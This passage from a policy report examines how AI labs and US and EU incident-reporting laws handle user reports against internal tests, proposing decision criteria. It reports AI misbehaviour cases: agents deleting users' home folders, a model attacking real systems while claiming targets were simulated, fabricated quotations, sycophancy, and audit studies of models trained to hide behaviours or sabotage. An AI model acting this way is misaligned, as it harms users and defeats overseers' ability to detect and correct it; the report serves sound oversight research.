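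The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The fourth kind is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

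Few of the AI cases from 2023 to 2026 would have met these definitions. The Codex deletions injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. Mythos 5's break-ins were cyberattacks, but the known damage was also far below the threshold. Some people died after long conversations with ChatGPT, but it would be hard to call a chatbot's agreement with its user a loss of control. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that California's definition of catastrophic risk also omits disinformation and discrimination.

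The fourth kind, such as Fable 5.1's made-up quotation from a user, leaves the most room for a lab's interpretation. If a lab attributes such an event to confusion, it may conclude that the model was not trying to get around its controls and that there is nothing to report. If it sees deliberate deception, it also has to judge how strongly the event indicates catastrophic risk. Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos 5 break-ins changed from a mistaken belief to recklessness within six weeks, so a lab's first interpretation is a weak basis for closing a case.

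The definition also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This keeps labs from having to report every test that succeeds in provoking deception, but it leaves out many red-team findings. Apollo's warning about the early version of Claude Opus 4, for example, came from such a test.

### When the clock starts

California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from "discovering" it, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. If a customer sends a lab logs that seem to show a model switching off the lab's monitoring, and the lab decides that the logs are misleading and closes the case, it could argue that it never discovered an incident.

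That argument is weaker in the other two states. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours can start once the developer has facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", even before it reaches a conclusion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same standard. If the customer's logs were convincing enough, the lab could break the law by dismissing them.

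In New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the reporting duty, and someone must first find out that the logs exist. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Customers cannot sue under either law. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A lab that sincerely and reasonably misread the logs would therefore not violate that prohibition.

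The customer could report directly to the state, because all three laws require a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. But officials must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public, so a report that a lab has overruled could reach the state and go unread. European drug regulators, by contrast, routinely screen patients' reports for new risks.

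California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so outsiders would have trouble checking what happened to a report. Each state will publish anonymised summaries instead. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's will follow in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. The summaries will cover incidents that officials have reviewed, so they will not show how many reports labs decided were not incidents. New York's office can add reporting requirements and could in principle ask for that number.

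### The European rules

Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control. It usually would not cover a chatbot or coding assistant in ordinary use. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than the American ones because harm to one person can be enough.

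The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it or that this is reasonably likely. The 15-day limit prevents the provider from investigating indefinitely before it reports. If someone has died, the provider must report even if it only suspects that the system was the cause. The provider also investigates the incident, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could make the cause harder to establish.

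Companies do not yet have to make these reports. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the rules defining high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Until those rules start to apply, the reporting duty covers no systems. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for the duty itself in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

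Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A company can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice or by other means, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

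The code does more than the state laws to bring outside reports into the process. A company that signs it agrees to look for incidents in news coverage, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) states that the company must also update the authorities every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. A reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible can be enough to require a report, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), but the company still judges whether its suspicion is reasonable.

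Good records would make that judgement easier to check. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, early signs of an incident are often scattered or overwritten by the time a company recognises it, so the Commission wants companies to document relevant information beforehand. If a lab keeps the reports it has overruled, an investigator can later see what the lab knew and when.

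The Digital Omnibus also lets an authority step in without waiting for the company. The EU's AI Office supervises most products whose maker also made the underlying model. It can act on a complaint, order the company to keep data and give access to its systems, inspect its premises, and appoint independent experts. For someone whose report a lab has dismissed, this may be more useful than a state office that doesn't have to read the report. However, the complaint must concern a breach of the AI Act, and a company doesn't necessarily break that law when its model flatters users or deletes their files.

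### Whistleblowers and auditors

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a lab has overruled a serious report. California and Illinois protect employees who report certain dangers, but New York's law has no such provision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the concerns with officers and directors every quarter. These requirements would prevent a central evaluator from quietly closing such a case alone.

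The Illinois provisions mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they protect reports of either a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. They would probably not have helped Shane Jones, who tested Microsoft's image generator in his own time, or the OpenAI staff who thought the GPT-4o update was too flattering. The state's general whistleblower law may still protect other employees who report violations.

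Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report, with redactions. The developer pays, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

The audit covers the developer's published safety framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The duty to report incidents is in a different section of the law, so the auditor does not have to check directly whether the developer reported every one. But to test whether the process works, an auditor could ask for the cases the developer has closed. If the developer had closed 500 cases, ten of them wrongly, an auditor who read 50 at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The law entitles auditors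 to the material they reasonably need, but it does not require them to take such a sample.

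## Criteria for letting a report outweigh an internal test

No incident-reporting law specifies how a lab should weigh a user's report against its own tests, so each lab needs its own criteria. Labs can use the AI cases from 2023 to 2026 to develop them, because in most of those cases it is now clear why the lab's evidence was right or wrong.

### The AI cases compared

| Case | Who reported it | The lab's own evidence | Why that evidence missed the fault or was right | Time to a decision | What settled it |
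|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 "getting dumber", 2023 | Regular users and developers | OpenAI considered each version smarter than the last | Most metrics had improved, but some prompts stopped working | Two months to a denial, another week to a partial concession | Outside tests of two versions, which supported some of the complaints |
| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | A Microsoft employee in his own time | His techniques did not bypass the filters | Harmful images could get through without a bypass | Three months | Press coverage |
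| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers, then users | Good offline scores and a good A/B test | No launch test measured sycophancy, and people often like flattery | Three days from the start of the rollout | Users' complaints and early monitoring |
| Early Claude Opus 4, spring 2025 | Apollo Research | Anthropic had noticed a related fault | It was right about that fault | Not public | More training and an informal check |
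| Codex decline, autumn 2025 | Many users | No decline in staff use or main metrics | Right about a large general fault, but it missed smaller ones | About six weeks | New tests of hardware, versions and long sessions |
| Slow calculations in Codex, 2025–26 | One user, Fitch | No large fault | No published check timed the affected libraries | 100 days after release, one day after Fitch's report | A short test that reproduced the slowdown |
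| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Many developers | Staff use and tests did not reproduce the problems | Staff often had a different build, and the tests were too narrow | About seven weeks | Tracing the faults to three software changes |
| GPT-5.6 deletions, July 2026 | A handful of developers | More overstepping than GPT-5.5, but rarely | Right about the direction, but it had not shown how much customers could lose | Days | Inspection of individual cases |
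| Mythos 5 break-ins, 2026 | Anthropic's own search, then AISI | The model wrote that its targets were simulated | The model's reasoning was a poor guide to its motives | Six weeks to withdraw the first explanation | Replays with changed information |

The table cannot show how often users are right. Complaints usually become well known because they were at least partly true, and labs seldom write about unfounded ones. The same disputes also included false alarms, such as BridgeMind's claim that its benchmark proved Anthropic had weakened Opus 4.6.

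The cases differ most in severity. Careless code and slow calculations wasted users' time and money, but the harm largely ended once the lab fixed the fault. When someone stops taking medication or loses a home folder, the harm may be permanent. More serious reports did not always get a faster response. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, while Microsoft acted on Copilot Designer's images only after three months and a CNBC report. Publicity seems to explain how fast the labs responded at least as well as severity does.

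Users usually noticed a real problem but often misidentified its cause. Many blamed cost-cutting for GPT-4's decline without evidence, and Laurenzo connected Claude Code's problems to a change in how it displayed reasoning. Fitch was an exception because he had tested his explanation before sending it. The labs' first explanations were no more reliable. Welinder suggested that users' expectations had risen, Cherny pointed to settings while a bug was still active, and Anthropic believed what Mythos 5 had written about its targets.

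No lab in the nine cases settled the dispute by rerunning its original test. In most cases, someone had to design a new comparison based on the report.

### Six questions for the evaluator

These questions can help a central evaluator decide how much weight to give the report and the internal test. Some come from rules that regulators, chart offices or software teams already follow. The other questions, and the order of the list, are inferences from the cases.

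| Question | Why it matters | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test cover the reported conditions? | One Claude Code bug appeared only after an idle hour | Inference |
| Has the test caught such a fault when somebody planted one? | A clean result from an insensitive test means little | Established in drug safety, experimental in AI |
| Is the report specific and reproducible? | OpenAI fixed the Codex slowdown a day after Fitch's report | Established in software and drug safety |
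| Are the reports independent? | Many maps of Sandy Island had one source | Established in drug safety |
| How severe and reversible is the harm? | Codex deleted whole home folders | Established in drug safety |
| How cheap is provisional action? | France imported the old Levothyrox formula before anyone knew the cause of the complaints | Established in drug safety and chart-making, but using a numerical threshold for AI reports is an inference |

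The questions about the test come first because an evaluator can often answer them in minutes from the lab's records, before contacting the user.

### What the test could have detected

To check coverage, the evaluator lists the conditions in the report and looks for each one in the test. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model version, the product and the user's location, since local laws differ. For an agent, the list should also include the session length, the connected tools and any break in the work. If the test omits a condition that the reported behavior depends on, the number of runs doesn't matter.

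Whether a report should outweigh an internal test also depends on the kind of user involved. Williams and Scurrell (2026) point out in *The Watchtower Imperative* that labs' red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who test for the failures they can imagine. A prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like ordinary conversation to a child. Some harms, such as emotional dependence, also build up over months, so a test of single answers cannot detect them.

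A test can cover the right conditions and still miss the fault. Researchers can measure how often this happens by planting faults in models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not admit to it. A language-model auditing agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong.

With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, without the usual chat format.

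These averages hide large differences between faults. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries from an automated auditing program called Petri, it found the deference in 41 runs but the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37. An overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a test detects the fault in a particular report.

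The results also depend on how the fault was planted. The best tool found 86.6% of behaviours in one group of models that had learned them from documents describing them. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. A lab that plants a fault in only one way could easily overestimate how well its test works. The agent's ten guesses also make it look more useful than it would be in practice, because a real investigator would not know which guess was right.

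Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on three models that acted as saboteurs. The automated agent exposed only one on its own. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the software had scored as most concerning. Three models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result is a good reason to have people read transcripts before using an automated audit to overrule a report.

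Labs can also check their tests against faults that occurred naturally. OpenAI knows that the GPT-4o update it withdrew was sycophantic, so any new sycophancy test ought to flag that update. If labs keep a copy of every faulty version they withdraw, they will gradually build a collection for checking new tests.

### What makes a report strong

An engineer can check a specific report without trusting the person who made it, and Anthropic attributed its Claude Code fixes to such reports. But if a fault is intermittent, failing to reproduce it is only weak evidence against the report. If the fault occurs once in 50 attempts on average, an engineer who repeats the user's prompt 50 times still has about a 36% chance of never seeing it.

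A lab also doesn't need to reproduce a reported behavior when a record shows what happened. If a log contains the command that deleted a user's home folder, the lab can accept that the deletion occurred, even if the model never repeats it. Reproducing it would still help the lab find the cause.

A vague report can deserve attention if the person who made it has often been right. If testers can say only that a model feels off, as some did with the GPT-4o update, the lab can ask them for the five conversations that bothered them most and look for a pattern. It can also record their concerns before each launch and count how many proved correct. If a third of a tester's past hunches were right, a reasonable starting estimate is that the next one has about a one-in-three chance of being right.

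Reports strengthen each other only if they are independent, so the lab should count separate users with separate logs and give extra weight to reports sent before the complaint became widely known. Public attention is a poor substitute for this count. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) suspect that likes and reposts on X made the scale of the GPT-4o problem obvious to OpenAI. Stories on Reddit about delusions that developed over weeks of using ChatGPT brought no comparable response at the time. Dai and colleagues think this was mainly because the problem was harder to fix, but perhaps also because it appeared on Reddit as a series of individual stories.

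A lab that tests a fresh batch of reports every week, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes tests that account for this repeated checking. They update as reports arrive and raise an alarm when one group of users appears to suffer disproportionate harm. The most promising version took somewhat longer to raise an alarm than a simpler test, but it identified groups with more severe harm and kept the risk of false alarms within the set limit.

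Analyzing reports separately for each group can make a large difference. Doctors first noticed that heart inflammation seemed common after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of reports to the American vaccine database VAERS helped show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that researchers could have found this sooner by dividing the reports by age and sex from the start.

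### When to act before the cause is known

Engineers who run online services often act before they understand a fault. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed serious incidents at Microsoft. Code faults caused 21.5% of them, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. They resolved 15.2% by going back to an earlier version, which is usually quicker. Most of these incidents were slow services or failed deployments, not harmful answers, but the same reasoning supports going back to an earlier version of a misbehaving model before finding the cause.

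Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *C* the loss from taking the provisional action, and *H* the harm the action would prevent if the fault is real. The lab bears *C* whether or not the fault exists. If it does nothing, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. Acting is therefore better when *p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose the action would do one twentieth as much harm as it could prevent, so the lab should act if the chance of a fault is above 5%. A report suggests a 20% chance. If a test that catches 90% of such faults then finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.4%, and the lab should accept the test result. If the test catches only 10% of them, the chance is still 18% after a clean result, and the lab should act.

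With the same 20% starting point and 5% threshold, a test must catch at least 79% of such faults for its clean result to outweigh the report. The auditing agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested with ordinary chat would meet this standard for the animal-welfare behaviour, which it found 94% of the time. It would fail for deference to users, which it found 27% of the time, even with Petri's help. If the harm were 1,000 times the burden of acting, the test would need to catch 99.6%, and few tests of model behaviour could do that.

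Each possible action has its own threshold for how likely the report must be to be right. Suppose a bug that deletes home folders would do 1,000 units of harm while the lab investigates. Asking users to confirm such deletions would do 1 unit of harm and prevent nearly all the damage, so it is justified if the report has more than about a 0.1% chance of being right. Withdrawing the model would do 400 units of harm, so it requires a chance above 40%. A report with a 20% chance of being right justifies the confirmation prompt but not the withdrawal.

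The downside of acting should include any harm the action itself does, such as losing useful improvements when a lab restores an old version. *H* should include only the harm the action would prevent, so it is zero if the restored version has the same fault.

Labs will rarely know these numbers precisely, but rough estimates are often enough to show which side of the threshold a case falls on. A lab could estimate the starting probability from past reports, for example by counting how many earlier complaints with complete logs described a real fault. The lab's incentives are a harder problem. The lab bears most of the burden of acting, while its users suffer most of the harm if it doesn't act, so even a lab with honest staff will be tempted to overestimate the burden and underestimate the harm.

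### Investigating, acting and accepting a cause

A lab needs the least evidence to investigate a report, more to act provisionally, and the most to conclude that a particular cause is responsible. Several labs got into trouble by treating these three decisions as one.

One specific report should be enough to start an investigation if the test did not cover the conditions the report describes. The lab does not have to think the report is probably right. OpenAI was right to investigate the Codex complaints even though its main metrics looked normal. A short check may be enough for a minor complaint, and the lab can close the case if it finds nothing.

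The threshold *C*/*H* governs provisional action, which the lab can take without knowing the cause. AISI paused its riskiest tests before anyone agreed on why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. If the lab waits for a full explanation, users keep suffering the harm. The lab should also tell users what it has done and what it still does not know, so that they do not assume a precaution means it has found the cause.

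Before accepting a plausible cause, engineers should ideally confirm that the fault disappears when they remove the suspected cause and returns when they restore it. The cause should also fit the timing of the fault and the people affected. Neither Claude Code's effort setting nor Codex's `$HOME` error explained every complaint.

Reassuring explanations need the same evidence. A lab can test causal claims such as "the user chose a risky setting" and "the model thought it was in a simulation" by running the older model with the same setting or by replaying the incident. Until it does, it should describe the event as confirmed and the cause as unknown, roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-4's laziness in December 2023.

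A confirmed cause may not be the only one, so the lab should check whether the complaints stop after the fix. If they continue at the same rate among users who have the fix, something else is probably causing them.

### When the internal test should prevail

A test that doesn't find the reported effect should outweigh the report if it covered the reported conditions and was sensitive enough to bring the probability that the report is right below the threshold. The ICARUS experiment met this standard for the report of faster-than-light neutrinos. OpenAI's Codex investigation met it for a large general decline, but not for Fitch's slow calculations.

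The internal test should also outweigh a report that relies on a faulty measurement, as BridgeMind's did. An evaluator can examine a user's method as strictly as the lab's own. But finding an error only removes that piece of evidence, and the reported problem may still exist.

Tests usually measure frequency better than reports do. A lab can prove from unhappy users' logs that a new model deletes folders, but not that it does so more often than the old one. For a similar reason, European regulators examining semaglutide were right to give trials and health records more weight than individual reports.

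Even when the test prevails, the lab should stay open to new evidence. It can record the conditions it tested and mark the report "not confirmed" as of that date. If another user later describes the same fault on a different kind of computer, the earlier result should not count against the new report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a related use for such records, which is to compare what happens after release with the risk analysis from before it. If overruled reports often turn out to be correct, the lab should lower its estimate of its tests' sensitivity.

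### Proposals modelled on drug safety

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would bring users' reports into AI monitoring more systematically. They differ mainly in what should trigger action.

Dai and colleagues want the organisation that runs a reporting system to combine individual reports and act when they form certain patterns. In one example, OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT. If they reveal widespread, dangerous sycophancy, it restores the earlier model and examines why its tests missed the fault. They contrast this with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes each complaint it receives to the company concerned. Companies have to respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no case in which patterns in the complaints led to further enforcement or legislation.

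Waiting for a pattern of reports suits mild faults that affect many people, but it would be a mistake for rare and severe ones. One well-documented deletion of a home folder is enough to justify a safeguard. An AI lab could keep its own version of the drug regulators' list of designated events, which might include irreversible deletions, encouragement of self-harm and attempts to switch off monitoring.

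In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) propose a first report that requires only what the person can reasonably provide, with each detail marked as known, estimated or unknown. Later reports could add the technical cause. This fits well with separating the decision to investigate from the decision about the cause. Sidhu and colleagues also found no standard way of triaging AI incidents and no widely used system for recording near misses. Only about half of the 11 developers whose published policies they reviewed described a dedicated process for investigating incidents.

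Two other proposals concern priorities. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) would classify each type of harm by phase, such as rare emergence or rapid expansion, and regulators could tighten supervision when a harm moved into a worse phase. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that a widely used system can look more harmful only because more people use it. If one chatbot has 300 reports from 100 million users and another has 30 from one million, the second has ten times as many reports per user. Both methods need good figures on how many people use each system, and often only the companies have them.

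Williams and Scurrell go furthest in distrusting labs. They argue that developers cannot ensure safety by evaluating themselves, and propose that outsiders run simulations, expert red-teaming and monitoring after release. The AI cases support part of this argument, since outsiders found several faults that the labs had missed. But Anthropic discovered the first Mythos 5 break-ins by searching records that no outsider could see. Outside evaluators would need such records to replace the lab's own work, and even then only the lab could repair the model.

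### Objections to giving reports more weight

Organised campaigns could flood a lab with false complaints, a risk that Dai and colleagues compare to "review bombing", in which crowds post hostile reviews of a product. A lab is harder to manipulate if it asks for evidence instead of counting complaints, because 1,000 people who repeat a false claim cannot supply 1,000 genuine logs. The lab can check logs against its own server records and give little weight to reports without logs. A campaign could still waste a lot of staff time, and genuine victims without logs might get less attention than they deserve.

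Reports can also come from a vocal minority. Software developers who post on GitHub are not typical of everyone who uses Claude, and the users who demanded GPT-4o back in August 2025 did not speak for all ChatGPT users. A lab should therefore use reports to choose which faults to look for, and measure ordinary use to find out how common they are. Some people, such as children or those in a mental health crisis, may be unlikely to complain, so a lab that waits for reports would miss much of the harm. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that, for medical AI, user complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough without active monitoring.

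Investigating reports can also intrude on users' privacy. Engineers may need the whole conversation to understand a fault, and it may contain medical details, company secrets or information about other people. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names. The least intrusive method is to let users choose which conversation to send and delete parts of it before sending it. Software can then search other traffic for the same fault and return only a count. Some faults will be harder to trace this way, because the missing details may be the ones engineers need. That is usually acceptable for a complaint about tone, but the lab has a stronger reason to ask for more detail when the harm is irreversible.

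Staff time is limited, and evaluators who face too many alarms start to ignore them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls it critical to weigh the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them. Initial sorting need not take long, though. If 100 reports arrive each day and each takes five minutes to read, one person can sort them in a little over eight hours. If five of them each need two hours of an engineer's time, that adds ten hours. Popular products will receive far more reports, so software would have to group similar ones first.

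Reports from people can also be at least as reliable as automated alarms. In the Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, people reported 38.3% of the problems with generative AI services, and 6.6% of the incidents they reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% for automated monitors. The false-alarm rate for public complaints may be higher, because the people reporting included Microsoft's own engineers and a formal incident record is likely to be more reliable than a social media post. Still, the figures show that a lab would miss many real faults if it relied only on its monitors.

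The most serious objection is that a lab which gives in to users will train its models to flatter them. Thumbs-up ratings probably helped make GPT-4o flattering. Users may also complain when a model rightly disagrees with them or refuses a dangerous request. If the lab changes the model in response to each of these complaints, it could make the model flattering even without training on ratings.

To avoid this, the lab should treat a report as evidence of what the model did, and decide for itself what the model should do. As OpenAI wrote after withdrawing the update, it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". A complaint that the model invented a quotation describes a fault whether or not the user liked the answer, but a complaint that it refused to praise a business plan does not. Before changing anything, the lab can compare the behaviour with its published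 rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. It should also keep unchecked complaints out of the reward signal and test for sycophancy after each fix.

### Who should decide, and by when

Central evaluators know best what their tests cover, so they should answer questions about coverage and sensitivity. They are less suited to making the final decision, because a report that a test missed something is also a criticism of their work. The product team has a different conflict of interest, since it usually wants to launch. For serious reports, the lab could let a safety officer from neither team decide on provisional action, with the power to restrict a model without the product team's consent. This suggestion is an inference from the cases, but the officer's role would resemble that of the European risk committee for medicines.

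Dai and colleagues note that a lab has the fullest information about its system and can change it directly, but it can also ignore or conceal what the reports reveal. An independent organisation can put pressure on the lab through the press or the courts, but it cannot change the model and may run out of money. Large customers are in between. A hospital, for example, can collect its doctors' reports about an AI note-taking system, warn staff about common errors and press the supplier to fix them. An outside reviewer could also read a random sample of the reports that a lab has overruled, which would take less work than repeating everything the lab did.

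Deadlines should depend on the harm. After a credible report of severe or irreversible harm, a lab could decide on provisional action within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger, which are the limits New York and Illinois set for reporting incidents. OpenAI decided to withdraw the GPT-4o update about three days after the rollout began, so a decision within 72 hours is feasible even for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

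When users report a loss of quality, two weeks would be a reasonable limit for telling them whether the lab is investigating and what they can do in the meantime. The lab should not set a deadline for accepting a cause, because that would encourage it to settle for the first plausible explanation.

The lab also needs a rule for what happens if nobody decides in time. If the reported harm is severe, the least disruptive suitable precaution, such as a warning or a confirmation prompt, could take effect automatically when the deadline passes. Somebody would then have to give reasons for removing it, so the lab could not overrule a serious report by leaving it unanswered.
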